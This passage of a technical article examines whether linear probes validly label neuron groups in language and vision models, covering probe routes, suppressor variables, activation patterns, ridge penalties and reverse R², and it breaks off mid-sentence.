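# The validity of linear-probe labels for neuron groups found without supervision

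## Neurons, linear probes and the ways a probe can name a group

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's rules. A network contains a very large number of simple units called neurons. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of studying networks. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and ask what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a human concept, such as toxicity in online comments, and look for the parts that correspond to it.

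A linear probe offers an easy way to name groups of neurons that an algorithm has found without concept labels. The probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's internal activity. If the toxicity probe points to group 17, researchers call group 17 "the toxicity group". Often the probe was trained earlier, on another layer and for another purpose. No published study appears to have tested this whole procedure, so the evidence has to come from studies of its parts. A name is a very short description, which makes it easier to mistake a hypothesis about the group for a conclusion. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has commonly made this mistake, and they want researchers to treat any description of a network component as a hypothesis until they have validated it.

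### Neurons and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy example with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gets a sum of 0.666. The example uses the nonlinear function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron, with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a sum of −3.018 from the same inputs, so its activation is zero. A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel.

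Most language models are transformers, which have two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers, which contain the neurons, process each position separately. The residual stream connects the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding (the vector that stands for the input token, a word or piece of a word) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this vector ("reads from" the stream) and adds its output back to it ("writes to" the stream). What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it.

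The contribution of a single neuron to the stream has a simple form. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of an MLP layer, leaving out bias terms, as

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x).

Here x is the residual-stream vector that enters the layer, kᵢ holds the reading weights of neuron i, f is the nonlinear function, mᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ is its value vector. The value vector is fixed after training, so only the activation that scales it changes with the input. In GPT2-medium, an older OpenAI model with 24 layers, each MLP layer has 4,096 neurons, while the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. The activations of one layer therefore form a list of 4,096 numbers, one per neuron, whereas each value vector is a list of 1,024 numbers in the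 same space as the residual stream. This difference almost entirely determines which probes can name which neurons.

Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo have gated neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes these neurons as having two sets of reading weights instead of one. The neuron passes one reading through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other reading. The product is the neuron's activation, and it can be strongly negative. When it is negative, the neuron subtracts its value vector from the residual stream, so the same neuron can add a direction on one input and remove it on another.

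In a transformer, a neuron in the strict sense is one unit of an MLP layer, read after the nonlinearity, and Wilam (2026) uses the word this way in *Calibrated concept profiles*. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it more loosely for any single dimension of any component's output, so that one layer of Google's BERT model has 768 neurons. Many of these are coordinates of a layer's output vector, not MLP units. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing how the model behaves. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no special status, unlike an MLP neuron, which the nonlinearity acts on separately. Results about coordinates may well hold for MLP neurons too, but they need to be tested there.

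### Linear probes

The linear probe in its general form comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, although Sharkey and colleagues trace similar classifiers in language processing back to 2015. The recipe is short. Take a trained network and freeze it. Run labelled examples through it, say comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless, and record the activations h at one place, the source layer. Then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that

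logit = w · h + b

is high for toxic comments and low for harmless ones. The function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns the logit into a probability. The vector w is the probe direction, with one weight for each number in h. With more than two classes, each class gets its own weight vector. For numerical targets a linear regression does the same job: Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the residual stream of Meta's Llama-2 models.

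Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because fitting a probe never alters the network. Their probes measure linear separability, which is how well a flat boundary in the space of activations divides the classes, rather than how much information a layer contains. Processing can't add information about the input, so the raw pixels of a photograph contain at least as much information about the lion in it as any later layer does. But the later layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, make the classes easier to separate, and the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

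High accuracy also doesn't mean that training put the concept there. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights, before any training, already cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Calling a concept decodable from some activations only means that a probe can predict it from them. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a model that represents only which country a place is in. A probe could still predict latitudes fairly well by giving each country's feature the right coefficient, but the information about where the countries are would then be in the probe, not the model.

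The direction can also be fitted in more than one way. Logistic regression looks for the w that best separates the examples. A method that takes less computation subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can separate classes better when their averages are a poor guide. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) fits one direction per concept and layer from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples. It uses the plain difference of averages to trace a concept back into the network, and a corrected direction to measure accuracy. This is defensible, but it means that the reported accuracy is not that of the vector used in the analysis. An accurate probe may also have misleading weights. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study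 of puzzle-solving networks, found on mazes that accuracy does not guarantee a reproducible direction.

### Groups of neurons and clusters of inputs

Activations over a dataset can be arranged in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Sajjad and colleagues describe each neuron by its column, and one aim of neuron analysis is to find similar columns. An algorithm can sort the columns into neuron groups without seeing any concept labels. Some algorithms group neurons by their weights or effects instead. Each group is only a list of neurons, and Sajjad and colleagues class clustering among the methods that need a human to interpret the result.

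Clustering the rows groups inputs rather than neurons, but people often confuse the two because both are called clustering in activation space. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis on image classifiers, clusters images by their representations in a hidden layer and compares the clusters with 300 known classes. Naming such a cluster is fairly easy, since anyone can look at the images in it. If nearly all of them show dogs, it is a dog cluster. A neuron group contains no images or sentences to look at, so something outside the group has to connect it with a concept, and the probe is used for this.

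### Four routes from a probe to a name

The retraining route goes back to the labelled examples. The researcher trains a new probe on the activations of only the neurons in the group and measures how well it performs. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, do this with neurons that an earlier probe has ranked. They retrain on the top few, then on more, until the accuracy comes close to that of a probe trained on all the neurons. Feucht and Bau explain a related tool, the k-sparse probe, which takes input from at most k neurons. When an algorithm has found the group without labels, the neurons are already chosen and only the retraining remains. This route reuses the original probe's dataset but not the probe itself, so it does not matter where that probe came from.

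The weight-sum route keeps the old probe and adds up the weights that fall on the group. The usual measure is a share,

share of group G = (sum of |wⱼ| over neurons j in G) / (sum of |wⱼ| over all neurons).

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, work in the opposite direction, from the probe to the neurons. They sort neurons by absolute weight and call salient the top neurons that together make up a given percentage of the total. Both methods require every neuron in question to have been an input to the probe. Durrani and colleagues allow for probes on a single layer or on all layers joined together, in which case a group may span several layers. A probe on GPT2-medium's residual stream has 1,024 weights, but none belongs to an MLP neuron, so there are no weights to add up for a group of MLP neurons, even one in the same layer. Wilam notes that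 one neuron may vary by tenths and another by tens, in which case equal weights stand for very unequal contributions. Standardising the activations first solves this problem, but weight can still be divided arbitrarily among correlated neurons.

The cosine route compares the probe direction with the neurons' value vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) give a good example in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a toxicity probe on the last-layer residual stream of GPT2-medium, using 90% of 561,808 labelled comments, and it classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly. They then kept the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe direction as "toxic vectors". The seven they list individually come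 from layers 12 to 19, all earlier than the layer where they trained the probe.

The comparison is at least well defined, since value vectors from every layer live in the space of the residual stream. One can say more when the neurons come before the source layer. The stream there is a sum, so (leaving aside the rescaling that many models apply between layers) the probe's logit is a sum too, and the direct contribution of a group is

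sum of mᵢ (w · vᵢ) over neurons i in G.

This is a better summary of a group than the average cosine, because a well-aligned neuron that rarely activates writes almost nothing. It leaves out indirect effects, where the group changes what later layers do. The formula doesn't apply to neurons after the source layer, because their output never reaches the probe. Their cosine with w can still be computed, but using it to name them assumes that the direction represents the same concept in later layers.

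High cosines should also be compared with what chance would produce. GPT2-medium has 98,304 value vectors, and if they pointed in random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the best match to any given probe direction would still have a cosine of about 0.15. Real value vectors are not random, so this is only a rough floor. Gurnee and Tegmark use a variant that looks for neurons whose input or output weights align with the direction of their space and time probes.

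The correlation route ignores weights. The researcher runs a set of inputs through the network, records the group's average activation and the probe's output for each, and correlates the two. The probe may sit in any layer, or even in another network. Network Dissection, a method for vision models that Feucht and Bau describe, is an extreme case. It matches a unit to a concept by measuring how far the image regions where the unit is most active overlap with the regions where a separate model detects the concept. Gurnee and Tegmark use the true coordinates and dates instead of the probe's predictions, so the probe's errors don't affect the correlation. One neuron in layer 19 of the smallest Llama-2 model has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The drawback of ignoring the weights is that anything that tends to accompany the concept will produce a correlation.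 Averaging can also hide a real relation if half of the neurons in the group become more active with the concept and the other half become less active.

| Route | What the researcher computes | What the probe and the neurons must share |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Accuracy of a new probe on the group's activations alone | Nothing: only the labelled examples carry over |
| Weight sum | The group's share of the old probe's total weight | The same activations: each neuron must be an input to the probe |
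| Cosine | Alignment of the group's value vectors with the probe direction | A vector space, the residual stream, but not a layer |
| Correlation | Correlation of the group's activation with the probe's output | Only the inputs |

A researcher who has a probe trained on another layer and does not want to train a new one can use only cosine similarity and correlation.

### Four claims that a name can make

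Calling a set of neurons "the toxicity group" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The decodability claim is that a probe can predict toxicity from the group's activations alone. The retraining route tests this directly. The claim is weak because probes do well even on untrained layers, and it will hold for many concepts at once if the group is large enough.

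The specificity claim is that the group has a particular connection with toxicity. The group should carry the concept better than a random set of neurons of the same size and with the same spread over layers. It should also respond to toxicity rather than to something that usually comes with it, such as swear words or anger. Wilam's work on code models, which reads neurons without a probe, includes a control for this second requirement. To find neurons for the Python "for" loop, Wilam compares prompts that contain such a loop with prompts where the word "for" appears in another role, such as inside a comment. This comparison excludes a neuron that responds to the word wherever it occurs. A probe trained only on loops and code without the word would have given that neuron a high weight.

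The writing claim is that the group adds the concept to the residual stream. The natural evidence for this is the cosine route together with the activations, which are needed because a gated neuron may subtract the direction it seems to promote. Correlation is poor evidence of writing, because a neuron can respond to one thing and write another. Gerstner and Schütze mention the possibility of a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin. They also find neurons that detect a direction and remove it, and across 12 models the balance shifts towards removal in the later layers. A group whose activity rises with toxicity could therefore be suppressing it.

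The writing claim can be checked without the probe. Geva and colleagues multiply a value vector by the model's embedding matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then look at the tokens that the vector promotes most. Lee and colleagues did the same with their toxic vectors and found mostly insults and obscenities. But people are good at seeing patterns in lists of words. When Geva and colleagues had graduate students annotate the top 30 tokens of each vector, the students matched 55.1% of the tokens in one model to a concept, but also 22.7% of those from random vectors. For GPT2 the figures were 37% and 16%.

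Finally, the use claim is that the network relies on the group when it handles toxicity. None of the four routes can establish this. Sharkey and colleagues argue that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses about which components are causally linked to a concept, and that confirming those hypotheses takes further work, such as interventions. The usual interventions are ablation, which sets the chosen neurons' activations to zero or to their average and measures what changes, and activation patching, which replaces the activations with those from another run or another model.

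Dalvi and colleagues ablate neurons in two places. They set neurons to zero in the probe's input and measure the probe's accuracy, which tests their ranking of the neurons. They also set neurons to zero inside the translation or language model itself and measure how much worse it translates or predicts text. Only the second ablation bears on the use claim, and a general loss of quality is still not evidence that the network used those neurons for one particular concept.

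## Theory: what a probe's accuracy and weights imply about neurons

A probe-based label can be wrong even when the probe and the neurons are in the same layer. The reasons concern what researchers infer from a trained probe's accuracy and weights. They are mostly elementary statistics, so they hold for any network, and moving the probe to another layer can add more problems but can't remove these.

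### Accuracy comes cheaply in wide networks

In a layer with enough neurons, a linear probe can predict almost any reasonably simple concept, even one unrelated to the network's training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, derive this from an older result about random features. If the activations of d neurons are functions of the input drawn at random, without regard to a concept z, a linear probe on them can approximate z as closely as desired, provided that z is a smooth enough function of the input and d is large enough.

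The proof is short. Any concept that meets the smoothness condition equals an average over all the possible random functions, each multiplied by some coefficient. A probe on d random neurons can use the same coefficients for the d functions that happened to come up. Its output is then a sample average, like the result of an opinion poll, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For k concepts at once, a mean squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes no more than

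d = kK²R² / (εδ)

random neurons. K is an upper limit on the size of a neuron's output (before a rescaling by 1/√d), and R is an upper limit on how complicated each concept is as a function of the input. The condition on R matters. The brightness of an image is a simple function of its pixels, but sarcasm is presumably such a complicated function of a sequence of tokens that no realistic number of random neurons would do.

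The argument applies to neuron groups too, which is why the decodability claim says so little about a group of several hundred neurons.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose to run the prediction backwards as well. The usual forward R² is the share of the concept's variance that the probe explains, with 1 for a perfect probe. For the reverse R², one predicts the activations from the concepts by linear regression and takes the share of the activations' total variance that this explains. If the activations are f = Az + μ + e, where μ is a constant and e is everything uncorrelated with the concepts, then

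reverse R² = variance of Az / (variance of Az + variance of e),

with each variance summed over the neurons. Take a group in which one neuron copies the concept exactly and 99 others, with the same variance, do something unrelated. A probe can read the one neuron and ignore the rest, so forward R² is 1. Reverse R² is 0.01.

Kutluozen and colleagues simulated less contrived networks and found that forward and reverse R² can differ widely in these too. The inputs were points in a square, and the probe had to recover their two coordinates. A fixed random function turned each point into 256 numbers, which went into a small ReLU network. When that network had random weights, forward R² came close to 1 at a width of about 100 neurons, while reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. The researchers also trained the same architecture to report the coordinates, once with weight decay (a penalty on large weights)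 and once without. At a width of 1,024, both networks learned the task perfectly and the probe's accuracy didn't distinguish them. Forward R² was 1.000 for both, but reverse R² was 0.9935 with the penalty and 0.7841 without it. They attribute this difference to the penalty discouraging the large weights needed to read a coordinate off a direction with little variance.

Probes on real models measure more than width. Kutluozen and colleagues drew simple scenes with people and animals and predicted twelve position coordinates from the 768-dimensional output of DINOv3-B/16, an image model. Forward R² was 0.88 for the trained model. It was 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe, so training still made a clear difference at this width. Reverse R² was 0.18 with training and 0.02 with random weights, a much larger difference in proportion.

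Reverse R² also needs careful reading, because it means little unless one knows how many independent directions the activations have. Twelve coordinates can't explain more of the variance than the twelve strongest directions of the activations contain, so a value of 0.18 is better than it sounds. Relative to this ceiling, DINOv3 scored 0.35 on one of the two drawing styles and the random network scored 0.05. Larger DINOv3 models predicted the positions better than smaller ones (forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914), but the positions explained less of their activity (reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169), perhaps because a larger model also represents more other things. On two standard benchmarks, the trained model had a higher forward R² but a lower reverse R² than its untrained copy, whose activations varied along only a few directions.

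It is still the more relevant number for naming groups, because calling neurons "the toxicity group" suggests that toxicity accounts for much of what they do, and forward accuracy is almost irrelevant to whether it does.

### A large weight doesn't mean that the neuron carries the concept

Suppose that one neuron's activation is the sum of a comment's toxicity s and its length n, and that another neuron's activation is the length alone:

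x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n.

Let s and n be uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The best linear probe for toxicity is x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1), because the subtraction removes the length and leaves s exactly. Neuron 2 gets half of the total absolute weight even though it has no relation to toxicity. Under the weight-sum route, a group of such neurons could therefore be the first to be labeled "toxicity".

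This example comes from brain research, where it appears in different notation. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes one electrode that records a signal of interest mixed with the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. A surgeon who used the size of classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave behind the tissue that needed removing. Statisticians call a variable like neuron 2 a suppressor.

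A suppressor can also have a positive weight, even one larger than the informative channel's. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have average activations of 1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 but equal averages in channel 2. The noise in the channels is negatively correlated, so adding them cancels part of it. The optimal weight on channel 2 is twice that on channel 1, although channel 2 alone carries no information about the class. With these weights, the classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone.

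The general formula makes the cause visible. For two classes with the same spread, the direction that best separates them is the Fisher discriminant, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives as

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within a class. Only Δμ has to do with the concept. The inverse covariance describes how to cancel the noise, and it can move weight from any neuron to any other that shares noise with it.

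Haufe and colleagues undo the damage by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix Σ of all the activations. In the toxicity example neuron 1 has variance 2, neuron 2 has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so

Σw = (2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0).

Neuron 2 now correctly gets zero. The result is called an activation pattern, and each entry is the covariance of one neuron with the probe's output. The weights and the pattern point the same way when the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in practice. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the probe direction as the one from which the concept is easiest to read, and the pattern as the one in which the activations move when the concept changes. The probe direction is enough to support a claim that the concept is decodable, but naming neurons requires something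 like the pattern.

How much this matters depends on the noise. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor was six times as strong as the signal and overlapped with it in one corner. They fitted probes to these datasets and compared the weights with the true location of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for plain logistic regression, 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. The corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the probes put large weights on a corner where only the distractor was active. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test, so replicating a weight does not rule out this error.

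Language models have the same problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes on the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted into a run without one. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the class averages, with a cosine of 0.99. These probes used coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, but the algebra is the same.

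The patterns were also more reproducible than the weights. When Mehrafarin and Konstas retrained each probe on five overlapping portions of the data, the two least similar weight vectors typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, against 0.99 for the patterns. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports a larger gap for directions fitted on separate halves of the topics. In one model, in English, agreement was 0.858 for differences of averages and 0.516 for probe weights. The layer and the regularisation weren't chosen to suit the probe, so this comparison may somewhat understate how reproducible its weights can be.

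### Whether a penalty on the weights helps

Haufe and colleagues argue that the penalty most researchers add to a probe doesn't solve this problem. Sparse weights can extract a signal that is present in every channel, and dense weights can extract one that is present in a single channel, so a sparsity penalty doesn't produce a list of the neurons that carry the concept. This is a strong argument against naming groups by the few neurons that keep nonzero weights under such a penalty.

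A penalty on squared weights, called ridge regression, is a different matter. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out what it does along each principal component of the activations (the uncorrelated directions into which one can divide their variation). Along a component with variance σ² and covariance c with the concept, a probe fitted to n examples with penalty λ gets the weight

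c / (σ² + λ/n).

Without a penalty, the weight is c/σ². A component that hardly varies then gets an enormous weight from even a slight covariance with the concept, which always arises by chance in a finite sample. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the squared weight of an unpenalised probe. As λ grows, the denominator becomes nearly the same for every component and the weights become nearly proportional to the covariances, so a very heavily penalised probe points along the activation pattern.

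So the penalty can help, but only a strong one achieves most of what Haufe's correction does, and it lowers the probe's accuracy. For birth years in Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found that exchanging activations between people along the unpenalised direction left the model's output as wrong as no exchange, with an error of 13.7. The best ridge direction reduced the error to 7.1, and heavier penalties raised it again. They chose the penalty by its effect on this error because choosing by accuracy would have favoured the unpenalised probe. Their theory covers regression on numerical targets, while most probes for concepts are logistic. A logistic probe trained with fewer examples than dimensions and hardly any penalty also tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes.

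### Effects on the cosine route and on ablation

The cosine method has the same fault, even though it doesn't add up weights. Suppose a residual stream has the two coordinates x₁ and x₂ from the toxicity example. A neuron whose value vector is (0, −1) only lowers the coordinate for length. Its cosine with the probe direction (1, −1) is 0.71, so it would count as strongly toxic, and it does raise the probe's logit. But its cosine with the pattern (1, 0) is zero. A researcher who has kept some activations from the source layer can calculate both cosines with very little computation, and a neuron that aligns with the weights but not with the pattern deserves suspicion.

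Ablating neurons in the probe's input won't expose a suppressor either. With x₂ set to zero, the old probe returns s + n, whose squared error is as large as that of always guessing the average, so neuron 2 seems indispensable. Retraining is more informative here. A new probe explains none of the variance of s from neuron 2 alone, half from neuron 1 alone, and all of it from both.

The weights can still help identify neurons that the network uses. If a later layer computes the same subtraction, neuron 2 contributes to how the network handles toxicity, and a study of the use claim should include it. But neuron 2 does not itself encode toxicity, and most readers would take a toxicity label to mean that it does.

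The pattern can also mislead in the same way as correlation. For example, a neuron for swear words gets a high value because swearing accompanies toxicity. Haufe and colleagues consider this less serious, because such a neuron is at least statistically related to the concept, while a suppressor may have no relation to it. But a statistical relation does little to support the claim that the neuron is specific to the concept.

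Explanation methods other than linear weights can have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the results of many popular explanation methods for a problem with two features, one of which is a suppressor. Most of them give the suppressor some importance when the noise is correlated.

### What changes when neurons form a group

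A group can predict a concept well when none of its members does. Suppose that each of 100 neurons has an activation that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0.1 for toxic comments and −0.1 for harmless ones. A single neuron classifies 54% of comments correctly, hardly better than a coin. Now add them up. If their noise is independent, the sum has an average of 10 or −10 and a standard deviation of only 10, since independent noise grows with the square root of the number of neurons. The share of correct answers is

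Φ(10/10) = Φ(1) ≈ 84%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 270 such neurons would reach 95%. Yet toxicity explains only 1% of the variance of each neuron, and therefore of the group. A label based on the 84% describes a property of the sum, and someone who looked at the neurons one by one would find nothing that deserved the name.

If the neurons share noise, so that every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 10 to 33 and accuracy falls to 62%. Adding more such neurons cannot raise accuracy above 63%. Algorithms that group neurons by similar activations tend to collect neurons that share noise, so such a group may well predict a concept less accurately than a random set from the same layer, even if its members are more closely related to the concept.

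If half of the 100 correlated neurons instead become more active with toxicity and the other half less active, the probe gives the two halves weights of opposite sign. The shared noise then cancels, and accuracy returns to 85%.

Redundancy makes a group's score depend on whether one sums or averages its weights. If a neuron that carries the concept is replaced with m exact copies, the formula of Emneby and colleagues gives each copy the weight c/(mσ² + λ/n), where c and σ² are now the values for a single copy. With a small penalty, this is about 1/m of the original weight, so the sum stays about the same and the average falls. For pattern values, the average stays the same and the sum grows, because each copy keeps its full covariance with the concept.

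| Group | Sum of weights | Average weight | Sum of pattern values | Average pattern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron that carries the concept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten copies of that neuron | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten copies and 90 unrelated neurons | 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

If groups are scored by average weight, a single neuron scores ten times higher than a group of ten copies of it. Summing the weights instead means that adding 90 unrelated neurons to a group doesn't lower its score. Neither result is sensible, and clustering algorithms that look for similar neurons will routinely produce groups of near-copies. A sparsity penalty makes things worse because it can put all the weight on one copy and none on the others. If the copies are split across groups, the label then goes to whichever group contains that copy.

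Real weights are also never exactly zero. If a score sums their absolute values, a group with a tenth of a layer's neurons gets about a tenth of the total even when the weights are pure noise, so larger groups score higher unless the score accounts for size. The average pattern value is the most robust of the four, though it still shrinks when a group contains neurons unrelated to the concept. That is arguably correct, since the label would be wrong for those neurons.

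### Predicting the neurons from the concept

Many of these problems arise because a probe is trained to recover a concept from activations, whereas a label is supposed to describe the activations. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend choosing the direction of prediction to suit the question. A decoder predicts concepts from activations and ignores all other variation in them. An encoder predicts activations from concepts, and its success is measured by the share of a layer's or a single neuron's variance that the concepts explain. Two concepts may be equally decodable while one explains far more of the activity, and Ivanova and colleagues would regard that one as closer to what the system represents. The same situation arises when someone has to choose between "toxicity" and "anger" as the label for a neuron group.

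Predicting neurons from the label, rather than the label from neurons, gives the desired results in the earlier examples. Toxicity explains half of the variance of neuron 1 and none of the variance of neuron 2. It explains 1% of the variance of the 100 weak neurons, however accurately they predict toxicity together. Copying a neuron doesn't affect these results, because toxicity explains the same share of variance in every copy as in the original.

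For a single concept, reversing the prediction is the same calculation as correcting the weights. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) fits concept directions for image models by regressing each activation on the concept label, which for a yes-or-no label reduces to the difference between the class averages. Haufe and colleagues show that for a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is exactly the covariance of each neuron with the label. This slightly weakens the case for the weight-sum route, because the corrected weights only compare each neuron with the labels and no longer depend on the probe.

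Reversal offers more when several concepts go in at once. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe each neuron of ResNet-50 as a weighted sum of concepts, for example

activation ≈ w₁ · P(dog) + w₂ · P(pet),

where P(dog) is the probability that the image contains a dog. (In an image model of this kind, a "neuron" is a channel, and its activation is an average over the image.) The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. A regression with a sparsity penalty first picks out promising concepts. A greedy search then adds them one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept no longer improves the prediction enough. Sparsity is harmless here in a way that it isn't for a probe, because it limits the number of concepts in the description and not the number of neurons that may carry a concept.

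Oikarinen and Weng test a neuron's description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new images, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. A different SigLIP model supplies the probabilities for the predictions. A label for a neuron group could be tested in much the same way, by predicting each member's activation from the label and measuring how much of that activation the label accounts for.

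Oikarinen and Weng's neuron 136 shows how a short name can mislead. Its highest activations come from snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and a researcher who looked only at those would call it a snow neuron. At lower activations, it responds to dog-like animals. The lower range matters because when Oikarinen and Weng ablated every neuron in turn, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on the network's predictions, and the top 10% for 31%. A snow probe might well pick out neuron 136, but it would not reveal the neuron's response to dog-like animals.

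Reverse prediction can also find structure that every forward probe misses. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) gives an example in which a network represents red and blue squares and circles as points in a plane, with a separate cluster for each combination of colour and shape. A straight line separates squares from circles, but clusters of the same colour sit at opposite corners, so no straight line separates red from blue. The colour probe is therefore right 50% of the time, which is chance. The clusters are easy to name, and a linear predictor that goes from concepts to clusters can identify all four. For a red square, it gives each cluster one mark for being red and one for being square, and the cluster of red squares scores highest.

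On real images, Laina and colleagues sort the representations into a fixed number of clusters with K-means, train a model to predict each image's cluster from its concepts, and measure how much information the concepts give about the cluster. Comparisons must use the same number of clusters, because more clusters yield more information. The method clusters inputs rather than neurons, so it doesn't label a neuron group directly. One could still apply it to a single group's activations by clustering the inputs according to how the group responds to them, then finding which concepts predict the cluster. This would describe a group that responds to red squares and blue circles, whereas a colour probe would indicate that the group is unrelated to colour.

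### What reversing the prediction leaves unsolved

A concept that a network encodes on a curve gets a low score, even if the encoding is perfect. Suppose that two neurons represent the time of day as a position on a clock face, with activations cos θ and sin θ for an angle θ between −π and π. The time determines both activations completely, but a linear regression of the activations on θ explains only 30% of their variance, because no straight line fits a circle. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their measures. Here a researcher can easily get a high score by entering the hours as 24 separate categories, or by entering cos θ and sin θ, but has to suspect the shape beforehand. When Kutluozen and colleagues varied the coding of the concepts in six pairings of a model with a benchmark, the comparison between the trained and the untrained network changed sign in two of them.

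A low reverse R² is just as ambiguous when the concept is rare or faint, because the score measures how much of the activity a concept accounts for, not how important the concept is. A neuron that detects bomb-making instructions and is otherwise inactive may contribute very little to its group's variance but could still be the reason a model refuses a request.

The regression can only divide the activity among the concepts on the researcher's list. If anger is missing from the list and correlated with toxicity, the regression attributes activity related to anger to toxicity. Adding anger helps if the two occur separately often enough in the data, but a longer list isn't always better. Ivanova and colleagues give the extreme example of describing sentences by every letter in every word, which would predict a language model's activations better than grammar does but explain nothing. An encoder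 is also correlational, like a decoder, so it doesn't settle the use claim.

The output of a probe from another layer can replace missing labels, as in the correlation route, but the probe's errors then affect the conclusions about the neurons. Suppose the toxicity probe removes only half of the influence of length, so that its output is s + 0.5n. Neuron 2 then has a covariance of 0.5 with this output, so it again appears related to toxicity even though it responds only to length. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in the extracted signal shows up in the pattern in this way, and they advise checking a probe's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

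## Experiments that rank neurons with a probe from the same layer

The theory shows that probe weights can mislead, but not how often they do so in real networks. The most favourable test uses a probe trained on the same activations that researchers want to label, and lets them pick the neurons it ranks highest. If the weights are unreliable even then, they are unlikely to be more reliable when the probe comes from another layer or when an algorithm has fixed the group in advance.

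Most of these experiments rank coordinates of a transformer layer's output vector. The main exception is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which studies MLP neurons.

### Ranking by probe weight

Dalvi and colleagues introduced the standard method on translation and language models made of LSTMs, a type of network that transformers have since replaced. They recorded activations on 20,000 sentences in which every word had a label, such as its part of speech, and fitted a logistic regression that minimises

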